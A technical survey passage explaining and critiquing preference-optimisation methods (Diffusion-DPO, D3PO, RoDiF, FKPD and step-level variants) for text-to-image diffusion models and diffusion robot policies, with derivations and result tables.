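Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, restate its derivation step by step. It starts with a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ for the whole trajectory. The reward of a finished image is then the average over the trajectories by which the model could have produced it:

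$$r(x_0, c) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0, c)}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big].$$

The penalty changes as well. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that Diffusion-DPO replaces the KL divergence between finished images with one between whole trajectories. The new penalty is at least as large as the old one, because two models can make the same images by different routes. In exchange, the optimal model has a familiar form:

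$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\exp\big(R(c, x_{0:T})/\beta\big).$$

The partition term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between winner and loser. However, this optimal model would also draw promising starting noise more often, whereas a real diffusion model always draws $x_T$ from the same Gaussian. The difference in the starting value $V^*(x_T)$ therefore remains whenever the two images began from different noise, as images in an existing collection may have.

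Let $\Delta_t$ be the log-ratio of the winner's step at time $t$ minus that of the loser's step. The loss on a pair of trajectories is $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta\sum_t \Delta_t)$, which still involves every step at once. Jensen's inequality gets around this. For a convex function such as $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}$, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times their average, so

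$$-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta T\Delta_t\big).$$

Training can minimise the right-hand side by picking one random step for each pair. *PopAlign* (2024), which adapts the method to reduce demographic bias in generated images, explains that this is why no update has to run the whole denoising process.

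The inequality also introduces the label copied to every denoising step. The table shows both sides for two steps with $\beta = 1$ and a total gap of 2.

| Gap at the first step | Gap at the second step | Loss on the whole trajectory | Average of the step losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.356 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.127 | 1.065 |

The trajectory loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the total. The step losses are lowest when the steps share the total equally, and they rise sharply when one of the winner's steps is worse than the loser's. Minimising them therefore pushes up every step of the winner and pushes down every step of the loser, including the good first step on a losing path in the two-branch example.

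An existing collection lacks the noisy samples that led to each image, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes samples made by adding noise to the finished image, using the forward formula from ordinary diffusion training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applies Jensen's inequality and then makes this substitution, marking it with an approximation sign. Kim and colleagues make the substitution before applying the inequality. In either order, the final loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss.

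After the replacement, every remaining quantity is a squared error in predicting noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big), \qquad e^w_\theta = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c)\|^2,$$

and likewise for the other three errors. Suppose the trained model's error on the noised winner is 0.95 and its error on the noised loser is 1.02, while the reference model's error is 1.00 on both. The bracket is −0.07. If $\beta T\omega_t$ is 10, the predicted chance that the winner wins is 67 per cent and the loss is 0.403.

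The weight $\omega_t$ can vary with the noise level, as in the version in *Linear-DPO* (2026). Kim and colleagues weight all noise levels equally and absorb $T$ into $\beta$, so readers cannot compare values of $\beta$ across papers without checking the formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* drops the log-sigmoid from its practical version of the loss. The resulting loss has no lower limit, because the model can always reduce it by predicting the loser's noise less accurately. It also lacks the weighting that kept language models from degenerating in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

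### The cost of using noised images

Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished images, which takes little compute and lets it train on any collection of labelled images, including those from other generators. But the noised samples may differ from those the model passes through when it generates an image. Kim and colleagues also object to the training target, which at every step is the noise that leads back to one particular finished image, regardless of what the model would have done from that point.

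*Inversion-DPO* (2025) tests the approximation fairly directly. It recovers a trajectory for each image by running a deterministic sampler backwards. One comparison used a single random step per pair, as Diffusion-DPO does, so the main difference was where the noisy samples came from. The recovered trajectories gave consistently better results than forward noising on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

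Kim and colleagues kept the noised samples as starting points but took the targets from two denoising models, one representing preferred behaviour and the other dispreferred behaviour. They compared this method with Diffusion-DPO on matched preference data. GenEval measures how well images match their prompts, and HPSv2 is a scorer trained on human preferences.

| Starting model and training pairs | Measure | Before training | Diffusion-DPO | Kim and colleagues |
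|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, images from full and shortened prompts | GenEval (higher is better) | 0.425 | 0.484 | 0.505 |
| Same | FID (lower is better) | 13.05 | 18.02 | 16.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, human comparisons | HPSv2 (higher is better) | 26.95 | 27.25 | 27.60 |
| SDXL, human comparisons | HPSv2 (higher is better) | 27.89 | 28.55 | 29.09 |

Diffusion-DPO achieved about half to three quarters of the rival method's gains on GenEval and HPSv2, so it works despite its approximations, but better targets help. Both methods made FID worse, which Kim and colleagues partly attribute to a mismatch between the training prompts and the photographs used for evaluation.

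### D3PO: the real chain, one step at a time

Yang and colleagues generated both images themselves, so they had the trajectories that were otherwise missing. Memory limits still prevented them from training on whole trajectories, so they looked for a loss that uses only one step at a time.

Their derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model on returns. It then replaces the return of each trajectory with $Q^*$, the return to expect after the trajectory's first step under the optimal policy. The model should choose steps with a high $Q^*$ while staying close to the reference, and Yang and colleagues give the solution as

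$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\,\exp\big(Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})/\beta\big).$$

Rearranged, this makes $Q^*$ equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a single step. Substituting the log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one step:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t, c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t, c)}\right).$$

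Replacing the return with its expectation introduces an error, because the later steps add their own randomness. Yang and colleagues assume that returns follow a normal distribution with mean $Q^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that $Q^*$ lies between $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$. With $\xi = \exp(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$, they state that the two preference probabilities differ by less than

$$\frac{(\xi^2+1)\,(e^{\sigma^2}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}$$

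with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof has two mistakes. It treats the mean of a ratio as the ratio of the means, and it uses a distance in Chebyshev's inequality where the square of the distance belongs. The stated bound can in fact fail. Take two steps with equal $Q^*$, a possible range of 1, independent returns with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta = 0.05$. The formula promises a difference below 0.039 at least 95 per cent of the time, but a direct calculation gives about 73 per cent.

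The general conclusion still holds because the error vanishes as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The substitution is therefore exact at the last denoising step, where the finished image is already known. It is usually least accurate at the early steps, when most of the randomness is still to come.

A loss on the first step alone would leave most of each trajectory unused. Yang and colleagues therefore take $T$ sub-segments from each trajectory, one starting at each step and all ending in the finished image. They assume that if a person prefers one trajectory, every step in it is better than its counterpart in the other. They compare this to game-playing programs that give every move in a won game a reward of 1 and every move in a lost game a reward of −1.

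The algorithm repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw a prompt and one starting noise $x_T$, then generate two images from it in 20 random denoising steps, saving every intermediate sample.
2. Ask a person which image is better. A tie contributes nothing to training.
3. Go through the steps from noisiest to cleanest. At each one, compute the log-ratios for both trajectories and update the model with the same label.

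Memory then only has to hold one step's gradients at a time. Yang and colleagues ran the method with $\beta = 0.1$ on four 32-gigabyte graphics cards, training only a small set of added weights.

### The omitted partition term

The formula for $p^*$ above lacks a partition term, so its probabilities generally do not add up to one. For two equally likely steps with action values of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, it gives 1.36 and 0.50 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. The proof goes wrong when it rewrites the objective as a KL divergence from the right-hand side and sets that divergence to zero, which is possible only if the right-hand side is a probability distribution.

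With the partition term restored,

$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} = Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1}) - \beta\log Z(x_t).$$

The subtracted term, $\beta\log Z$, is the value of the state, so the log-ratio measures an advantage rather than an action value. If $Q^*$ also counts the KL penalties of later steps, this advantage is exactly $A^*$, the advantage of the optimal penalised policy. Yang and colleagues' $Q^*$ leaves those penalties out, so their $\beta\log Z$ is the state's value when only the current step is penalised.

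The omission does no harm at the first step, because both trajectories start from the same $x_T$ and the term cancels. From the second step on, the two trajectories are in different states. Suppose partway through generation the winner's noisy sample has a value of 6.5 and the loser's has a value of 5.0. The next step takes the winner to 6.4 and the loser to 5.3. The winner's action value is still higher by 1.1, but its step had an advantage of −0.1, while the loser's step had an advantage of +0.3. D3PO nevertheless makes the winner's step more likely. Ren and colleagues trace the same mismatch of states through the gradient of the loss.

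The example also helps to locate the error in the copied label, which is that it credits the latest step with everything earlier steps had already achieved. A preference for the finished image is still reasonable evidence that the winner's noisy samples were more promising. The reward arrives only at the end, so every sub-segment of a trajectory has the same return, and the winner's sub-segment has the higher return at every step.

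Other methods keep the term. Cheng and colleagues handle it through the advantage in their theorem about video frames. Zhang and colleagues define advantages under the reference model, which adds a KL term to the log-ratio. For two Gaussians of equal variance, that term is proportional to the squared distance between the models' noise predictions. Their loss includes one such distance term for the winner and another for the loser. They interpret these terms as letting the model move further from the reference on preferred trajectories than on dispreferred ones.

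### A good layout with poor details

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, illustrate the problem with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog." One image wins because it shows both animals in the right arrangement. The other has finer background detail and more natural contact between the animals. Early denoising steps mostly determine layout and later ones determine texture, so the label is right for the early steps and wrong for the late ones. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise objects that the preference order of two images can change during denoising. Both papers criticise Diffusion-DPO and D3PO for this. Weighting the steps differently with a discount would not correct a wrong label.

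### D3PO's experiments

Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO on goals that a computer can measure, to compare it with methods that need a numerical reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make images that compress to small files, images that stay large when compressed, and images that score highly on an automatic aesthetic predictor. The prompts named 45 common animals. Training lasted 400 epochs of 80 images each, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

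D3PO used only the order of each pair, while the methods it was compared with used the actual rewards. Those methods were DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues; DPOK, which adds a KL penalty to DDPO; and a reward-weighted form of ordinary training. D3PO performed nearly as well as they did, which suggests that reducing a score to a comparison loses little. All three goals were automatic measures, however, so the labels contained none of the disagreement found among human raters.

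The remaining experiments used human labels and no scorer:

| Goal | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deformed hands | 1,000 images per epoch for 5 epochs, all from the prompt "1 hand" | The share of normal hands rose markedly, though some deformities remained |
| Fewer deformed anime characters | Deformed or not, on images from 442 prompts | Deformities fell quickly at first and then levelled off |
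| Safer images | 1,000 images per epoch for 10 epochs, from 14 suggestive prompts | The trained model consistently produced safe images |
| Better match to the prompt | 4,000 pairs per epoch for 10 epochs, from 16 evaluators | Raters preferred D3PO to three alternatives |

For hands, anime characters and safety, the researchers generated seven images from the same starting noise and marked the bad ones. Every unmarked image counted as better than every marked one, with no ranking within either group. One person labelled the safety images and another checked them.

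In the prompt-matching experiment, which gives the clearest comparison, five raters judged each image for 300 prompts. They favoured D3PO in 55.7 per cent of cases, the reward-weighted method in 18.7 per cent, the original model in 14.7 per cent, and a model fine-tuned only on preferred images in 11 per cent. The automatic scorer ImageReward also ranked D3PO first, at 0.27, and the reward-weighted method second, at 0.17. The experiment shows that D3PO can learn from human comparisons, but it does not show how much copying one label to every step reduced D3PO's performance, because none of the alternatives assigned separate credit to each step.

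Liang and colleagues later compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with automatic scorers, and D3PO did less well:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.53 | −0.163 | 5.365 |
| D3PO | 20.76 | −0.124 | 5.527 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.98 | 0.112 | 5.505 |
| DDPO | 21.06 | 0.082 | 5.591 |

All three methods improved on the original model on every measure. D3PO did worse than DDPO on each measure, even though DDPO also gives every step the same final reward. Liang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and the methods differ in both training data and losses, so the table does not isolate the effect of copying labels.

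### When a copied label is good enough

DDPO's results suggest that a uniform signal can train a model well, and there is a mathematical reason. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) writes DDPO's uniform weight as the final reward minus a baseline. *DIA* proves that this weight and one specific to each step differ by a term that averages to zero. This is because the gradient of a step's log-probability averages to zero over the steps the model might take from $x_t$, and multiplying it by whatever quality $x_t$ already had leaves the average at zero. Uniform credit therefore adds noise to the update without biasing it.

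The argument extends to D3PO when the trained model and the reference are identical. The sigmoid then gives every pair the same weight, so the average update increases each step's probability in proportion to how much that step improves the image's chance of winning. In the experiments without a scorer, Yang and colleagues generated new images in every epoch and used the latest model as the next epoch's reference, so each epoch started with the two models identical. Within an epoch, this result holds only approximately, because the weights start to differ between pairs as the model moves away from the reference.

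Fresh samples also help with good steps on losing paths. In the two-branch example, copied labels at first give no reason to prefer branch A. Once training has improved the second step, new paths through A win more often, and the labels begin to favour A. Diffusion-DPO lacks this correction because it trains on a fixed collection of images. If the images with better layouts in that collection tend to have worse details, training can make the model produce worse details in its late steps.

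Averaging out the labelling errors takes many comparisons. Suppose the gap between two images is the sum of 20 independent, normally distributed contributions of equal size, one per step. The sign of any one contribution matches the final label only 57 per cent of the time, and distinguishing that from chance with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200 comparisons. With 1,000 steps, the match rate falls to 51 per cent and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 10,000.

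## Robot policies and mislabelled comparisons

A robot controlled by a diffusion policy runs a complete denoising chain for every movement, so an episode is a sequence of chains. When a person compares two episodes, a single verdict covers every movement and every denoising step. Some verdicts will also be wrong, because annotators get tired, disagree or change their criteria. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) proposes a method for both problems.

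### A whole denoising chain as one action

Two clocks run at once. Let $n$ count the robot's control steps and let $k$ count denoising steps down from $K$ to 0. At control step $n$ the robot observes $s_n$, draws pure noise $a_n^K$ and denoises it into $a_n^0$, the movement it carries out. Vatsa and colleagues merge the two sequences into one decision process by treating the entire chain as a single action:

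$$s_n^+ = (s_n, a_n^K), \qquad a_n^+ = (a_n^{K-1}, \dots, a_n^0).$$

The environment then supplies the next observation and new noise. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its $K$ Gaussian denoising steps.

For the labels they adopt the regret preference model, applied to two actions from the same state. The value $V^*$ of that state appears in both advantages and cancels:

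$$P(a_w^+ \succ a_l^+ \mid s^+) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{A^*_w - A^*_l}{\alpha}\right) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{Q^*_w - Q^*_l}{\alpha}\right).$$

The temperature $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the noise schedule, sets how reliably people choose the better action. With a KL penalty, $Q^*$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole chain plus a partition term. That term also cancels, which leaves

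$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \Delta = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_w^{k-1}\mid a_w^k, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_w^{k-1}\mid a_w^k, s)} - \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_l^{k-1}\mid a_l^k, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_l^{k-1}\mid a_l^k, s)}.$$

"Per-step advantage" therefore means one advantage per control step. The loss sums all $K$ denoising log-ratios inside one sigmoid, so it constrains only their total and does not assign credit to individual denoising steps. D3PO instead applies a separate sigmoid to each denoising step.

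In return, the loss needs neither Jensen's inequality nor artificially noised samples. This trade-off is more practical for robots than for image generators, because the chains in these experiments have 4 to 20 steps and each sample is a short list of motor commands instead of a picture.

The cancellation requires the same starting noise as well as the same scene, because $a_n^K$ is part of the state.

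### From single actions to episodes

Vatsa and colleagues collect one label per pair of episodes because asking people to compare individual movements would take too long. They copy that label to every control step, much as D3PO copies a label to every denoising step, and the episode loss sums one sigmoid per control step.

After the first movement, the two robots are usually in different states. If the losing robot has just knocked over a tower of blocks, its next movement may be an excellent recovery, but training on the copied label still makes that movement less likely.

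The derivation also fails, because neither $V^*$ nor the partition term has to cancel between different states. If the two were equal, they would offset each other and the log-ratio would be exactly the advantage. In RoDiF they differ, because $V^*$ assumes optimal behaviour without a penalty, while $\beta\log Z$ includes the penalty on the current action. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions worth 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $V^*$ is 1 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.62, so the better action has an advantage of 0 and a log-ratio of 0.38. In a state where both actions are worth 1, the advantage and the log-ratio are both 0. The best actions in these two states are therefore equally good under the regret model, but their log-ratios in the loss differ by 0.38.

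Robot developers can instead return the machine to an earlier state. In *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator who sees a mistake rewinds the robot to just before it, resets the scene and demonstrates the right movement. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) adopts the same procedure. The failed attempt and the correction start from the same state but soon diverge. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) also notes this limitation for its human corrections.

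Wu and colleagues fill the gap with synthetic actions. For each state on the failed path, they calculate a smooth movement that rejoins the corrected path and use it as the preferred action. For states on the corrected path, which have no bad action to compare with, they use the same action as both winner and loser, so these comparisons have no effect on training.

FlowPRO tests its state-matching method on four two-handed tasks with real robots, starting from two pretrained models. Success rates were 92 to 99 per cent, against 87 to 95 per cent for a method that compares whole trajectories. The gain was 3 to 7 percentage points in each of the eight combinations of task and model. FlowPRO's loss has other additions, so matching the states may explain only part of the gain.

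### Each label as a cut

RoDiF's treatment of wrong labels comes from an earlier reward-learning method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the Bradley-Terry model becomes deterministic, and a person always picks the better action. Each label then rules out every parameter setting whose policy ranks the pair the other way, cutting away part of the parameter space. A single flipped label is therefore enough to remove the policy the person wants, which correct labels never remove.

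The remedy is to give each candidate policy one vote for each label it agrees with, and keep the policy if it has at least $\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$ votes from $N$ labels. The conservativeness level $\gamma$ is an upper estimate of the share of flipped labels. With three labels, one of them flipped, and $\gamma = 1/3$, the desired policy gets two votes and is kept.

As long as $\gamma$ is not set too low, the wanted policy is never ruled out, but other policies may also remain, and training is not guaranteed to find the right one. Xie and colleagues narrowed the choice by keeping 16 candidate reward models and requesting labels for pairs that the models ranked differently. In their simulated walking task, 30 per cent false labels lowered their method's score from 459 to 417, while a standard method's score fell from 444 to 277. RoDiF trains a single policy on a fixed set of labels, so it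 does not narrow the choice in this way.

Gradient training needs a smooth version of the count. For $M$ pairs of episodes with $H$ control steps each, Vatsa and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{H}\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) - \nu(1-\gamma)MH\Big]\right),$$

where $\nu$ is a constant close to 1. The inner sigmoids are soft votes, and they account for much of the robustness. The table compares the weight that one label has in the gradient when $\alpha = 1$, leaving aside the outer factor that all votes share.

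| Gap $\Delta$ between winner and loser | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight of a soft vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −4 (policy contradicts the label) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| +4 (policy agrees with the label) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the policy contradicts most, which is harmful if those labels are wrong. A soft vote loses influence once the policy clearly contradicts it. All gaps are zero at the start of training, so every label begins with full weight.

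The level $\gamma$ mainly determines when training has done enough. Far below the threshold, the outer function is almost a straight line and the gradient hardly depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too low, the total never reaches the threshold and training keeps fitting the flipped labels. If $\gamma$ is above 0.5, the untrained policy already meets the threshold, because every soft vote starts at one half. One reason to set $\gamma$ above the share of flipped labels is that a correct verdict on an episode can still be wrong about some of its movements, and each of those adds a wrong vote.

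*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for random flips in another way. If a known fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(w, l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(l, w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the flips. It needs the flip rate itself, whereas RoDiF needs only an upper bound on it. However, random flips may be a poor model of real disagreement. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) reports that this type of correction worked very well on image preferences with artificial flips but poorly on real ones, where many unusual labels express minority tastes.

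### Results on five manipulation tasks

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks that a robot arm can complete in more than one way. They chose one way as preferred and trained the policy towards it. The alignment rate is the percentage of episodes that follow the preferred way, and the success rate is the percentage that complete the task. Each cell gives the alignment rate first and the success rate second.

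| Task | Preferred way | Before training | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Pass the obstacles on the left | 20.3 / 78.0 | 88.0 / 88.0 | 86.0 / 86.0 | 84.0 / 84.0 |
| Pushing | Red block to red target | 19.6 / 57.7 | 68.2 / 52.6 | 74.8 / 56.1 | 66.1 / 54.0 |
| Sorting | Red block, then blue | 22.8 / 82.0 | 38.2 / 83.9 | 33.8 / 79.4 | 32.6 / 84.0 |
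| Aligning | Push the box from inside | 81.7 / 5.0 | 90.0 / 12.0 | 89.0 / 8.3 | 86.3 / 8.3 |
| Stacking | Red, blue, green | 26.1 / 23.0 | 51.7 / 28.8 | 42.9 / 25.0 | 41.1 / 27.0 |

Alignment rose on every task, and on Avoid and Pushing most of the gain remained when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. The effect on Sorting was much weaker, and most episodes still followed another order. Vatsa and colleagues describe success rates as slightly higher after training, but on Pushing success fell from 57.7 to 52.6 per cent even without flipped labels. The figures for Aligning and Stacking come from 20 evaluation episodes, so a single episode changes a rate by 5 percentage points.

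On Avoid and Pushing, the two tasks with the best results, the researchers set $\gamma$ according to the noise they had added: 0 for clean labels, 0.3 for 20 per cent flipped and 0.4 for 30 per cent. A developer with real annotators would not know the flip rate. On the other three tasks, the researchers used 0.45 throughout, which is a fairer test, but the gains were smaller.

The artificial noise was also fairly easy to average out. For Avoid, the researchers collected 20 preferred and 20 rejected episodes, paired each preferred episode with every rejected one, and flipped the labels on a random selection of the 400 pairs. Each episode therefore appears in 20 pairs, and even with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the chance that most of an episode's labels are wrong is only about 2 per cent. An annotator who consistently misjudges certain episodes would do more damage.

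Ordinary DPO on the same pairs is the cleanest comparison because only the loss differs. The two methods performed about equally with clean labels, but DPO's performance fell more as the share of flipped labels grew. In a further test on Pushing, RoDiF remained robust until about 45 per cent of labels were flipped. Beyond 50 per cent it learned the opposite behaviour, as it should when most labels favour that behaviour.

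Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three variants of DPO from language modelling: CPO, which adds imitation of the preferred examples; IPO, which is designed to reduce overfitting; and SimPO, which uses a margin and no reference model. They do not name the task, but RoDiF's figures are the same as those for the Avoid task. The table cells again give alignment and success.

| Method | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
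|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| CPO | 69 / 76 | 70 / 77 | 71 / 78 |
| IPO | 63 / 65 | 47 / 49 | 58 / 69 |
| SimPO | 43 / 43 | 9 / 10 | 21 / 27 |

RoDiF is best in every column, but its lead over CPO is largest with clean labels and shrinks as noise increases. Flipped labels did not hurt CPO at all, so RoDiF's advantage over it comes from steering the policy more effectively. IPO and SimPO did better with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with 20, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

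The researchers then varied the three settings on Avoid with 20 per cent flipped labels:

- **Temperature $\alpha$.** A value of 1 worked much better than 0.1. At a low temperature the votes are almost all-or-nothing and provide little gradient. The geometric argument assumes a temperature near zero, so the working method operates well away from the case that the theory covers.
- **KL weight $\beta$.** The best value was 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ the votes saturated and the policy stayed with its old behaviour, while very small values led to jerky movements and collisions.
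- **Conservativeness $\gamma$.** It had to match or slightly exceed the true flip rate, and 0.8 was too high. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern for rewards: with 20 per cent false labels, $\gamma = 0$ did clearly worse, but 0.3 did little harm.

### Approximating the likelihood instead

Shan, Fan and colleagues had already trained diffusion policies directly on preferences in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024). Their method, FKPD, uses the same approximations as Diffusion-DPO, with recorded actions in place of images. Vatsa and colleagues object that these approximations bias the objective. They did not include FKPD in their experiments, so how much the exact likelihood helps remains untested.

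FKPD's main contribution is its penalty. FKPD reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference policy instead of the trained one, and the recorded data can stand in for the reference. The penalty then becomes the ordinary denoising loss on that data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\rho\,(e_\theta^w - e_\theta^l)\big) + \mu\, e_\theta^{\text{data}}.$$

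The errors $e_\theta$ are defined as in Diffusion-DPO, $\rho$ scales the preference term, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Diffusion-DPO the reference model's errors are constants, so the loss can fall while the policy gets worse at denoising both actions, provided the error on the losing action grows faster. FKPD's last term directly counteracts this.

Shan and colleagues measured how much performance changed during preference training, relative to its starting level:

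| Penalty | Three robot-arm tasks | Three simulated walking and running tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (FKPD) | +40% to +59% | +15% to +75% |
| Usual KL, as in Diffusion-DPO | +7% to +61% | −34% to −89% |
| None | −42% to −100% | −95% to −101% |

Wu and colleagues found the same failure on a real robot. After one round of training on a packing task, plain DPO succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts and made even the preferred actions less likely than under the reference. Adding imitation of the preferred actions raised success to 87 per cent, but imitation alone reached 90 per cent. The comparisons improved on imitation alone only when the researchers also penalised large log-ratios in either direction, which raised success to 94 per cent.

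FKPD outperformed contrastive preference learning, the trajectory-level method of Hejna and colleagues, on four of six robot-arm tasks. But FKPD trained a diffusion policy, while contrastive preference learning trained a simpler Gaussian one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the policy type.

### Training with a reward

When a task has a measurable goal, developers can use reinforcement learning instead of preferences. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) presents DPPO, which treats each denoising step as a separate action within the robot's sequence of movements. DPPO calculates one advantage per movement, the return minus the value of the robot's state, and applies it to all the denoising steps that produced the movement, with less weight on the noisier ones. Credit within a denoising chain therefore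 depends only on a step's position. On a furniture assembly task, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on a real robot. A Gaussian policy with 88 per cent success in simulation failed every attempt on the real robot.

*Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) argues that DPPO's long combined sequence can make learning inefficient. The paper's method treats all the random noise as part of the robot's situation, so the denoising chain becomes a single deterministic calculation.

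*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of training with human preferences. An annotator compares pairs of single states, such as two positions of the robot's arm, and a Bradley-Terry scorer is trained on 1,024 of these pairs. Reinforcement learning then maximises the score, with a KL penalty at every denoising step. Because the annotator labels individual states, the method doesn't need to copy a label for the whole episode to each state.

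In a block-pushing task, the robot learned to avoid a forbidden area, but success fell from 98 to 90 per cent and episodes took about twice as long. In two block-stacking tests, where the preferences favoured neater stacks, success rose from 88 per cent to 92 per cent in one and 96 per cent in the other. A weak KL penalty sharply reduced success on the pushing task because the scorer contained no information about the original goal.

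## Comparing candidates drawn from the same noisy sample

Training can compare several next steps drawn from the same noisy sample $x_t$, because the program only has to keep $x_t$ in memory and draw fresh noise for each one. Doing the same with a robot would require an operator to reset the scene before each new attempt. Comparing the candidates gives each denoising step its own label instead of a copy of the label for the finished images.

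Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea SPO in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, a retitled revision of their *Step-aware Preference Optimization*. Ren and colleagues developed TailorPO (tailored preference optimisation), and *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* presents latent preference optimisation (LPO). All three methods rely on a scorer because people can't reliably judge noisy candidates, and they differ most in how that scorer works.

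### One step of training

At each trained step, the methods do the following:

1. Draw several candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Take the highest-scoring candidate as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and update the model on this pair.
4. Choose one candidate as the starting point of the next step.

All three use a 20-step sampler with the noise switched on. The loss is the one-step DPO loss of D3PO, except that the winner's step and the loser's step start from the same $x_t$. For the optimal model, each scaled log-ratio equals $V^*(x_{t-1}) - V^*(x_t)$, where $V^*(x_t)$ is the partition term $\beta\log Z(x_t)$. That term is now the same for both candidates, so subtraction removes it:

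$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x^w_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} = V^*(x^w_{t-1}) - V^*(x^l_{t-1}).$$

The label therefore only has to identify the more promising candidate. In the two-branch example, branch A has a value of 1.434 and branch B has 1. A Bradley-Terry label based on those values would favour A 61 per cent of the time, and training would make the log-ratios of the two first steps differ by the correct 0.434. Labels copied from the reference model's paths made the two first steps look equally good.

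This result requires a scorer that computes $V^*$, and none of the three has one. TailorPO's scorer, for example, estimates the average reward that the current model would reach from a candidate. This average starts at 1 for both A and B. As training improves the second step, the average from A rises towards 1.76, and the scorer starts to score A higher than B.

| | SPO | TailorPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|
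| Candidates per step | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Scorer | PickScore, adapted to noise | Any scorer of clean images | The diffusion model's own network |
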